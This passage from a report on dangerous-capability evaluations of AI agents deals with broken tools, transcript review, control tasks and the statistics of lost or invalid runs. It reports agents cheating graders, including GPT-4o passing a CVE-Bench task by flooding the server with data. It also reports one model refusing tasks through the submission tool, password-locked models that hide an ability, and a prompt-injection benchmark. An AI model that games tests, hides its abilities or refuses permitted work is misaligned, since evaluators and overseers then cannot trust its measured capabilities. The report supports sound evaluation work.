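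The last step can easily mislead because unsolved runs tend to be longer, and a longer run has more chances to contain a blank reply. Blank replies could therefore turn up in more of the unsolved runs than the solved ones without having caused the failures. Comparing only the first 50 messages of each run would help. Repairing the tool and rerunning the tasks would be much more convincing, and Kirgis and colleagues likewise advise against causal claims without some kind of experiment.

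### What 6,390 cyber transcripts contained

In a short summary of its cyber study, the UK AI Security Institute reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered the provider's policy detector in 30%. Two agents made tool calls in under half of their turns, although they were instructed to call a tool every turn.

UK AISI's full case study doesn't quite match this. It labels the models of two unnamed developers A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. A keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy flag in 31%, so the first two figures seem to describe the same model. B4 refused most often, with the phrase in 30% of its transcripts.

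The researchers found the extent of B4's problem by plotting transcript lengths. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." B4 typically submitted this text through the flag-submission tool. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt, and the harness responded to each refusal as it would to a wrong guess.

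Because B4 refused by calling a tool, its tool-call rate was nearly perfect, unlike those of the other B models. Someone who checked only whether the agents were using their tools would have concluded that B4 was working especially well. This case illustrates why the institute recommends checking results by several methods.

Refusals produce the same misleading zeros as silent failures, though strictly they are a different problem, since nothing was wrong with what the model received. The institute could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never attempted, and it did not rerun them. It concluded that B4's success rate might have been much higher without the refusals.

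Two other findings could point to faults in the set-up. The researchers set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, yet A3 and A4 hardly used any. The models may have received the setting and still reasoned little, or the setting may not have reached them, as happened with gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock. A1 ended one attempt with a long, florid message saying that it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. The institute discusses this as an example of resignation, but it could equally be an accurate report of a missing file. An evaluator can find out by looking in the sandbox.

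The model-based part of the review was fairly basic, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-4.1 read the agents' messages one at a time, because it was less reliable when given whole transcripts, and the researchers only spot-checked its labels. It read the agents' commentary but not the tool outputs or the hidden reasoning. It could therefore find an agent giving up but not a file reader returning blanks. (The team did check the log of tool-call parsing errors separately, and found a negligible number.)

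The scan also suggested that B5 had almost no problems, although the keyword search had found a policy flag in nearly a third of its transcripts. Both results can be right, because the scan covered only some of the tasks and measured the share of *messages* with a problem, which a single policy flag among several hundred messages barely affects.

All nine models came out between February 2024 and May 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The ways the problems escaped notice are still relevant, because current models can also refuse through a tool.

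### Half the tasks in tau-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to look for faulty tasks instead of faulty runs. They reanalysed tau-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated passenger, looks things up in a database and must follow the airline's policy. The tasks are not dangerous, but the benchmark has the same parts as a dangerous-capability test: instructions, tools, a changing environment and an automatic grader.

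The team started with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which better agents did relatively worse, and wrote a rule based on these patterns. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the transcripts along with the expected answers and judged whether the grader had wrongly recorded a failure. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine had expected answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. One of these last eight was a silent failure, in which the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

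The score in question is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task. Averaged over 13 models, it was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 tasks that remained. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as capability that the original benchmark had hidden. The arithmetic supports a more modest reading. The two halves are the same size, so if *x* is the average score on the excluded tasks,

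*(x + 40.0) ÷ 2 = 20.8, which gives x = 1.6%.*

The agents almost never succeeded consistently on the 25 excluded tasks, and removing 25 near-zero scores from a set of 50 roughly doubles the average, whatever caused the low scores. The average agent was consistent on the equivalent of 10.4 out of 50 tasks before the exclusion and 10 out of 25 after it, so the average rose without anyone observing a new success.

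The reanalysis shows that those 25 near-zeros were poor evidence of inability. To learn what the agents could do, someone would have to repair the tasks and run them again. The 40.0% is a fair estimate of the overall score only if the repaired tasks turn out to be about as hard as the others. If they were much harder, the score could stay near 20%, and if they were all easy, it could reach 70%.

The search was also biased, because reviewers were told to stop as soon as they saw that a run had succeeded. They could therefore find tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that were unfairly easy. This is reasonable if the concern is missing a dangerous capability, but it means the corrections could hardly have lowered the average. Low success rates also guided the search, so excluded tasks were more likely to have low scores. The hand check limits this problem, since the researchers had to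 name a specific fault in each task they excluded.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, 25 such tasks would be inconclusive. An evaluator should report the score on the sound tasks, the number of faulty tasks, and the range of possible scores on the full set. They shouldn't claim that the model's ability has doubled.

### Reviewing transcripts for cheating

The largest public account of automated review on cyber tasks is about scores that are too high. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported a search of the centre's old evaluation logs for agents that solved tasks by cheating.

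CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models each receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark with examples, the original score, and the intended solution. Each model returns its findings with reasons, message numbers, and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases where the average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

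Agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a server a request crafted to put it in an endless loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, and the grader recorded a success because the server was unresponsive. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench flags, and none succeeded.

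These rates are lower bounds from older models. More recently, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a 14.1% rate for GPT-5.4 on cyber tasks. That figure isn't comparable with CAISI's, which counts only cheating that led to a solution.

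Much of CAISI's method also suits a search for silent failures. Its reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so the team gave them the score. The reviewers also raised many false alarms about unusual solutions until they could compare them with the intended one. For the cyber range, a reviewer who had the intended solution would know that the configuration file should contain a password, so a blank reply would stand out. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers and reducing false alarms later, because it is harder to notice what a lenient reviewer has missed.

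Reading other evaluators' transcripts can help too. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and it learned from logs posted by other evaluators that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which to use.

### Is transcript review necessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation of agents requires transcript review, which they call the "only mechanism" for verifying that an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure.

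One objection to reviewing transcripts is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but reply that designers can't foresee everything an agent will do. Their reply is good for cheating but weaker for broken tools, because a scripted replay like Xiao's can find tool faults before any model runs. These include some that a reviewer would probably miss, such as out-of-date scan results.

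But no test of the environment would have revealed that B4 was refusing tasks through the submission tool, because the environment was working. Evaluators can learn what an agent did only from a record of the run, so they need to review that record before counting a string of failures as evidence of inability. Calling review the "only mechanism" is an overstatement, though, because replays and paired runs can also verify parts of an evaluation.

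Another objection is that reviewers make mistakes of their own, so somebody has to evaluate the reviewer, and so on without end. The evidence on their accuracy is mixed:

- On the tau-bench tasks, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty but also flagged 12 sound ones. Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9. Since the researchers had the models' labels before they finished their own check, these figures may flatter the models.
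- In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 turns of agent work on four scales, using detailed rules for each task. Its scores agreed closely with the average of three experts (a kappa of 0.851, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).
- *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave models 275 records of runs by teams of agents and asked which of ten kinds of runtime fault had occurred, and where. The best result was 24.8% for the kind of fault and 22% for the kind and place together.

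The last result is the most relevant to silent failures and by far the worst. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but models seem to do well with a specific question and detailed rules, and badly when they have to diagnose an unknown fault. That is a reason to write narrow rules like the one for empty replies. If a reviewer is asked only to "look for problems" and finds none, that is weak evidence that the run was sound. If real cases of a fault are rare, evaluators can test the reviewer by deliberately breaking a tool in a few practice runs and counting how many of those failures it finds.

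Human reviewers also disagree with each other. An Amazon team had separately checked the same 50 tau-bench tasks by hand and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them, about as many as Sonnet 4.5 did. So human labels are a standard for the reviewer to meet, but they can be wrong.

Reviewing transcripts also costs money. UK AISI paid about £30 per question to review 90 failed transcripts. At that rate, asking one question of all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, or somewhat less because failed runs are the longest, and the study used about ten questions. Human checking would add to the cost. Critics argue that an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that review is cheaper than running more evaluations, because a reviewer reads a transcript only a few times, while an agent has to process its growing history at every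 step. Evaluators who can't afford to review everything can start with text searches, which cost almost nothing, and use the reviewer only for the failed runs that their conclusion depends on.

A harder limit is that reviewers can't find what the harness never recorded, as Shaw found with a benchmark that had saved only percentages. If a harness logs a file before the scaffold truncates it, a reviewer will see the password in the transcript and wrongly conclude that the agent had it. UK AISI could count B5's policy flags because they appeared in the transcripts. If the provider had quietly switched to a weaker model instead, the transcripts might not have shown it.

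## Control tasks and the arithmetic of lost runs

Transcript reviewers find some broken runs and miss others. The evaluator still needs to know what to do with the runs they found and how far the missed faults could have lowered the score. Both answers depend on how often the tools fail. The most direct way to measure this is to run control tasks, which will always be scored as solved if the test is working.

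### How a small fault rate dilutes a score

Suppose a successful attack on the cyber range takes *k* tool steps, and each step has a probability *s* of failing silently. The failures are independent of each other, and the agent can't recover from any of them. One step works with probability 1 − *s*, so all *k* steps work with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. If the agent would solve the task in a share *p* of runs with working tools, the evaluator will observe

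*observed rate = p(1 − s)ᵏ*

Even a fault rate of 2% per step leaves only about 45% (0.98⁴⁰) of 40-step runs intact, so a true success rate of 20% appears as about 9%. The table shows the effect of the same fault rate on tasks of different lengths.

| Steps needed | Runs with no fault | A true 20% appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 18% |
| 20 | 67% | 13% |
| 40 | 45% | 9% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |

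The model is equally good at all four tasks, but its score falls as the tasks get longer. Evaluators expect roughly this pattern from a model reaching the limit of its ability. In its 2024 guidelines, METR predicts success rates near 1 on the easiest tasks and near 0 on the hardest, and treats a very different pattern as a warning sign. Faults that accumulate over long runs can produce the expected pattern, so this check may not reveal them. METR also treats low scores on relatively easy tasks as a warning sign, but a 2% fault rate has little effect on a five-step task.

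Agents that recover from faults lose far fewer runs. If an agent recovers from a share *r* of faults, *s* in the formula becomes *s*(1 − *r*). An agent that recovers from half of them keeps 67% of its 40-step runs. One that recovers from nine in ten keeps 92%, so a true success rate of 20% would be measured as about 18%. Stronger models are probably better at finding workarounds, in which case broken tools would exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models.

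The formula doesn't fit faults that recur in every run. If a file reader always lacks permission and there is no way around it, the success rate is zero on tasks that need the reader, and other tasks are unaffected. If one task in five has such a fault and the tasks are equally hard, the average score falls by a fifth, however many runs the evaluator adds.

Dividing the observed score by the share of intact runs gives a corrected score that is very sensitive to the estimate of *s*. An observed 9% over 40 steps becomes about 13% if the fault rate is 1%, 20% if it is 2%, and 30% if it is 3%. The value of *k* should be the number of steps that a successful run needs. The average length of the logged runs may be much shorter if most agents gave up early. The calculation is useful for judging whether a fault could matter, but it can't replace repairing the tool and running the test again.

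### What a score of zero rules out

When the agent never succeeds, multiplying its observed success rate to correct for dilution still gives zero, but lost runs affect how high the true success rate could be.

If the true success rate is *q*, the chance that *n* sound runs all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For 50 runs, the limit is 5.8%, and the approximation 3 ÷ *n* gives 6%.

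If only a share *f* of the runs were intact and the evaluator doesn't know which, each run succeeds with probability *fq*, so the limit on *q* rises to 5.8% ÷ *f*. With 45% of runs intact, the limit is about 13%, more than twice what it would be if all 50 zeros came from intact runs.

It is useful to know how many runs broke, because an evaluator who assumes that none did will report a limit of 6%. Finding out exactly which runs broke hardly helps further. It would leave the evaluator with 22 or 23 sound runs and no successes, for a limit of 12% to 13%.

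The same formula gives the number of runs it takes to rule out an unreliable skill:

| True success rate to rule out | Runs needed if all are sound | Runs needed if 45% are intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 33 |
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 133 |
| 1% | 299 | 671 |

Published limits may differ slightly because they can be calculated in several ways. Shaw's limit of 8.2% for zero successes in 43 attacks comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk of error between the upper and lower limits. The one-sided calculation used here gives 6.7%. Either is reasonable if the evaluator names the method.

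These limits also apply only to the tasks, scaffold and budget tested. They account for bad luck in a limited number of runs, but not for the possibility that the agent would have solved the task with a different scaffold.

### Runs known to be invalid

Dilution comes from unnoticed faults. When reviewers find broken runs, the evaluator can bound their effect on the success rate without assuming why they broke. Suppose 100 runs produce 5 successes, 65 sound failures and 30 invalid runs. With working tools, the success rate would have been 5% if all 30 invalid runs had failed and 35% if all 30 had succeeded. Dropping the invalid runs gives 5 out of 70, or about 7%.

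The range from 5% to 35% covers what these 100 runs could have shown. Another 100 runs would have gone differently by chance, and including a standard 95% interval at each end to account for this widens the range to about 2% to 45%. That is a wide range, but it accurately reflects what the evaluator knows after losing almost a third of the runs.

The 7% figure is much more precise, and it is a fair estimate if the invalid runs would otherwise have been as likely to succeed as the others. This would be plausible if, for example, a power cut stopped 30 sandboxes before the agents had done anything. It is much less plausible when an agent's actions affect its chance of encountering the fault, as when the file reader could fail only for agents that opened a file.

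Differences in run length alone can create this problem. Suppose that in 100 runs with working tools, 20 would succeed after 80 steps each and 80 would fail after 10 steps each. Suppose also that each step has a 1% chance of a fault that ruins the run, and that the evaluator detects every fault. On average, about 9 of the 20 runs that would have succeeded finish without a fault, along with 72 of the other 80. Dropping the 19 invalid runs gives a success rate of 9 out of 81, or 11%, when the true rate is 20%. Counting all the invalid runs as failures gives 9%, and counting them all as successes gives 28%, so the range between them includes the true rate.

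Rerunning only the 19 broken runs doesn't fix this either. More than half of them were on their way to a solution, but their replacements start from scratch, so about 4 succeed and the total comes to 13 out of 100. The evaluator should repeat the whole set with the repaired tool, including runs that had not encountered the fault. Alternatively, the evaluator could repair the tool and continue each broken run from the point where the fault occurred, which keeps the agent's progress. METR's guidelines allow this.

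Clinical researchers have a similar problem with patients who leave a trial early. The FDA's version of *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (ICH E10, 2000), an international guideline, covers trials meant to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. It requires reviewers of these trials to consider how many patients dropped out and why. The reasons matter because patients who leave when a drug isn't working differ from those who leave because they moved house.

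Evaluators also have to decide whether a fault invalidates a success. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect framework, gives instructions for checking transcripts in its *AGENTS.md*. The default checks cover refusals, wrongly formatted answers, successes achieved by unintended means, and outside problems such as rate limits and missing software. For each check, the evaluator decides whether a positive finding should invalidate successes, failures, both or neither.

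A rule that excludes runs with network errors only when the agent fails raises the measured success rate. Keeping the successes makes sense, because the agent solved the task despite the error. But suppose a fault affects 40 of 100 runs and halves the chance of success from 20% to 10%. The 60 unaffected runs produce 12 successes and the affected runs produce 4. Excluding the 36 affected failures leaves 16 successes in 64 runs, or 25%, although the agent would have solved only 20% with working tools. An overestimate is the safer error in a test for danger, but the evaluator should say that the rule causes it.

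### Positive controls

Evaluators can apply this arithmetic to undetected faults only if they know roughly how common the faults are. To show that a test can detect success, they run a *positive control*, a task that a working test must register as solved. If the control fails, something in the test is broken. Evaluators can build a control in several ways, each of which leaves out some part of the path between the task and the score.

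| Control | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted solution | The environment, the tools and the grader | The provider, the chat template and how the model responds |
| A task the same model has solved before | The provider, the template, the parser and the shared tools | Files and services that only the dangerous task uses, and refusals that only it triggers |
| A reference model on the dangerous task | The task, its tools, the scaffold and the grader | Faults that affect only the model under test |
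| A password-locked model | Whether elicitation can recover a hidden ability | Faults in another model's set-up, and abilities that are harder to recover |

**A scripted solution.** For the cyber range, a script would open the configuration file with the agent's own file reader, take the password from the reply, connect to the database and submit the proof of entry. Unlike replaying the read requests, this also shows that the password works and that the grader records the break-in. The script should get the password only from the tool's reply, because a script with the password typed in would solve the task even when the file reader returns nothing.

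A script that calls the tools directly skips the software that parses the model's requests. To test the parser too, the evaluator can replace the model provider with a small program that returns prewritten replies in the model's usual format. The scaffold then parses these replies and runs the tools as it would for a real model. Such a run costs almost nothing even at 400 steps, so it can also reveal whether the scaffold starts losing messages late in a long run. It can't show whether the real provider would deliver those messages to the model.

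One control is a task the same model has solved before. Shaw's ten trivial tool tasks were such a control, and they showed that one model couldn't make tool calls. A harmless version of the dangerous task is more informative. For example, the model could log in to a practice database with a password from a file, using the same machine and tools as in the dangerous task. If it does this reliably but never breaks into the real target, a broken file reader is an unlikely explanation.

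The model may attempt the harmless control but refuse the dangerous version. An easy control may also need far fewer steps than the dangerous one. Evaluators can reduce both problems by including several cyber tasks of increasing difficulty, with the easiest well within the model's ability and at least one of those easy tasks long.

METR recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are already familiar, such as GPT-4 at the time, and checking that its score is about what one would expect. This tests the dangerous task itself, which the other model-based controls may not do. But a reference model on another provider uses a different template and service, so its success doesn't show that the model under test received its messages correctly.

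A reference model that solves the task only occasionally is a poor control unless the evaluator runs it many times. If it normally succeeds in 30% of runs, it will fail five in a row about 17% of the time even when everything works. The hardest tasks may have no reference model, because no model has solved them. A scripted solution is then the best check that the task is possible.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a related check for faulty services. Before the full evaluation, evaluators run the model on a small exploratory set, compare its results with published scores from its developer or others, and investigate any large discrepancy. This can catch a bad template or a heavily compressed model, but a developer's score may also be higher because it used a better scaffold.

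The network also gives two to five items as an example size for an exploratory set, which is too few for this comparison. A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly will get three or fewer out of five right about 26% of the time. If it is badly degraded and answers only half correctly, it will still get at least three right 50% of the time. A score of three out of five is therefore weak evidence of whether the service is degraded. The evaluator would need dozens of questions to detect anything less than a near-total failure.

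A **password-locked model** is a capable model trained to behave like a weaker one unless its prompt contains a particular password (unrelated to the database password). METR suggests using such a model as an adversarial check on an evaluation. It is mainly useful for testing elicitation, because the evaluator knows the model has the ability and can see whether the usual methods bring it out.

Suppose the model solves 12 of 20 tasks with the password and 1 of 20 without it. A second team without the password then applies the evaluation's normal prompting and fine-tuning. If the score rises to 11, the procedure can recover an ability hidden in this way. If it stays at 1, the team would have judged a capable model incapable, and a similarly low score from the real model deserves much less trust. The runs with the password also serve as a reference-model control, since they show that the tools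 and grader work.

A good result doesn't prove that the procedure would uncover every hidden ability. Developers create the lock through training, and it may be easier to undo than a habit of underperforming acquired in some other way. The check is also of little use to outside evaluators who can only prompt a closed service, because it requires a specially trained version of a model and, for a full test, permission to fine-tune it.

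### What a perfect set of controls proves

Ten successes in ten controls look reassuring, but they are weak evidence that faults are rare. The limit for zero successes works equally well for zero failures:

| Controls, all solved | Fault rate that remains possible (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These per-run rates apply only if the controls are as long as the scored runs and use the same tools. Thirty successful controls of five steps each contain 150 steps without a fatal fault. That is still consistent with a fault rate of about 2% per step, which would ruin about 55% of 40-step runs. An evaluator who relied on those controls could believe that at least 90% of the scored runs were sound when fewer than half were.

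When an agent scores zero, the evaluator can use the control results to adjust the upper limit on its success rate. Fifty failed runs give an upper limit of 5.8% if every run was sound. If ten control runs of the same length all succeed, at least 74% of runs were probably sound, which raises the limit to 7.8%. If 30 out of 30 controls succeed, the limit is 6.4%. Because the two estimates each have a 5% risk of error, the combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.

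Controls use money that could have paid for more attempts at the dangerous task. If an evaluator can afford 60 runs, spending them all on the dangerous task gives a limit of 4.9%, but only on the unsupported assumption that nothing broke. Using about 12 of them as controls gives the lowest combined limit, 7.8%, provided all the controls succeed. Scripted controls make the choice easier because they don't use the model and can run hundreds of times. The evaluator can then reserve the expensive controls for checking the provider and the model.

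The evaluator should examine a failed control before blaming the tools, because a model may make a mistake on a task it usually solves. If a fault did cause one failure in 30 controls, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from about 10% to 15%. It is better to find the fault, repair it and start the controls again than to accept the higher limit.

### The same problem in drug trials

Drug regulators worked through this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. If a trial finds no difference between a new drug and a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have detected an effect, perhaps because patients forgot to take their pills. The FDA's text of E10 defines *assay sensitivity* as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

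A trial that finds a difference shows that it could detect one, but a trial that finds nothing gives no such evidence. For the same reason, a genuine break-in shows that the cyber range works, while a series of failed attempts doesn't.

A common remedy is a trial with three groups. One receives the new drug, another a placebo, and the third an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo but the new one doesn't, the trial was evidently able to detect a working drug, so the new drug's failure is evidence against it. The equivalent for the cyber range would be to run the model under test, a dummy agent that does nothing, and a reference model that can solve the task. The dummy should always fail. If it passes, the grader records success too easily.

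Tests of whether a drug causes a particular harm resemble dangerous-capability evaluations even more closely, because in both the reassuring result is that nothing happened. E10 says that such a study should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause the harm. Otherwise, similar rates of harm in the drug and placebo groups might only mean that the study could not detect the harm.

E10 sometimes accepts past trials as evidence instead, if similar trials regularly detected the effect and the new one was run just as well. For some conditions, including depression and anxiety, that history is too inconsistent, because well-run trials often fail to distinguish drugs known to work from a placebo. An evaluator who relies on last year's successful controls makes the same kind of argument, and it is weaker if the provider, scaffold or sandbox has changed since. Mixing the controls in with the scored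 runs is safer.

The guideline also covers incentives. A company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has a strong reason to run a careful trial, since most mistakes make a difference harder to find. A company trying to show that two treatments do not differ much has less reason to prevent those mistakes, because they can help its case. A developer that hopes to find no dangerous capability likewise has less reason to prevent mistakes that could hide one. Requiring controls in advance partly corrects this, because a badly run test will then fail them.

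The comparison with drug trials has limits. In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign similar patients to each group, and the established drug treats the same disease as the new one. A control task may be much easier than the dangerous task, so an agent can succeed at it in a test that would still miss the dangerous skill. Evaluators also have no equivalent of the established drug when they test for a capability that no model has yet shown.

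### The counts to report

A percentage omits most of the information a reader needs for these calculations. The table gives the counts for an invented evaluation on the cyber range.

| Count | Runs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 120 | Runs that the evaluator committed to in advance |
| Started | 116 | The sandbox failed to start in the other 4 |
| Blocked | 6 | The provider's filter stopped the run |
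| Invalid | 20 | Reviewers confirmed a fault: 14 blank file reads and 6 crashes |
| Sound | 90 | Started runs that were neither blocked nor invalid |
| Delivered | 72 | Sound runs in which the logs show that the model received the password |
| Solved | 3 | Runs in which the agent reached the database |

The model succeeded in 3.3% of sound runs and 4.2% of those in which it received the password. Thirty planned runs gave no usable result, so the rate over all 120 could be anywhere from 2.5% (3 of 120) to 27.5% (33 of 120). Someone who saw only the 3.3% would not know that the evaluator had lost a quarter of the planned runs. The report should also give the number, length and results of the controls, and the same counts for each task, since one broken task can account for most of the invalid runs.

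The evaluator should set the planned number of runs and the rules for invalid ones before seeing any scores. The international network's glossary describes such advance commitment, or *preregistration*, as best practice for AI evaluations. It makes selective reruns and exclusions harder.

Current guidance covers much of the information behind these counts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency. The draft covers language models and agents, and one of its three parts is on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. It asks evaluators to keep full logs, label each run as debugging, development or final, and record the provider and whether safeguards were on. It also asks them to document any fault they find and consider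 rerunning the affected part of the evaluation. The network leaves problems specific to agent evaluations to other documents, but says that many of its practices apply to agent evaluations too.

The guidance covers statistical uncertainty more thoroughly than lost runs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. That interval shows how much the score might vary with a different set of similar questions. If 10 of the 17 wrong answers were failed requests, the model might have answered as many as 93 correctly, which is above the interval. ISED asks evaluators to disclose limitations and possible sources of error, which could include failed requests. But neither ISED nor the network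 specifically asks for the number of blocked or invalid runs.

AI developers usually publish their results in system cards, which vary widely in how much detail they give about the tests. When a card leaves out the number of lost runs, the omission matters most for low scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so readers didn't need to worry that lost runs had hidden some of its ability on that test, as they would have if the score had been 3%.

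Developers sometimes have good reason to keep the details of dangerous tests private. ISED advises evaluators to withhold material that could help an attacker, such as hazardous questions or successful jailbreaks. The number of runs ruined by a crash or a blank file is of almost no use to an attacker, so evaluators can normally publish it even when the tasks are secret.

Rounded percentages can also introduce errors. In the prompt-injection benchmark that Shaw audited, someone had calculated statistical significance by multiplying rounded percentages back into counts. Shaw's replacement harness saves a record of every run, including the scoring rule, the model, the software versions and a code that identifies the exact set of scenarios. Llama followed none of the planted instructions. Readers can use the published counts to calculate an upper limit on how often it would follow them, which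 is 6.7% over all 43 attacks or 7.0% over the 41 that reached the model.
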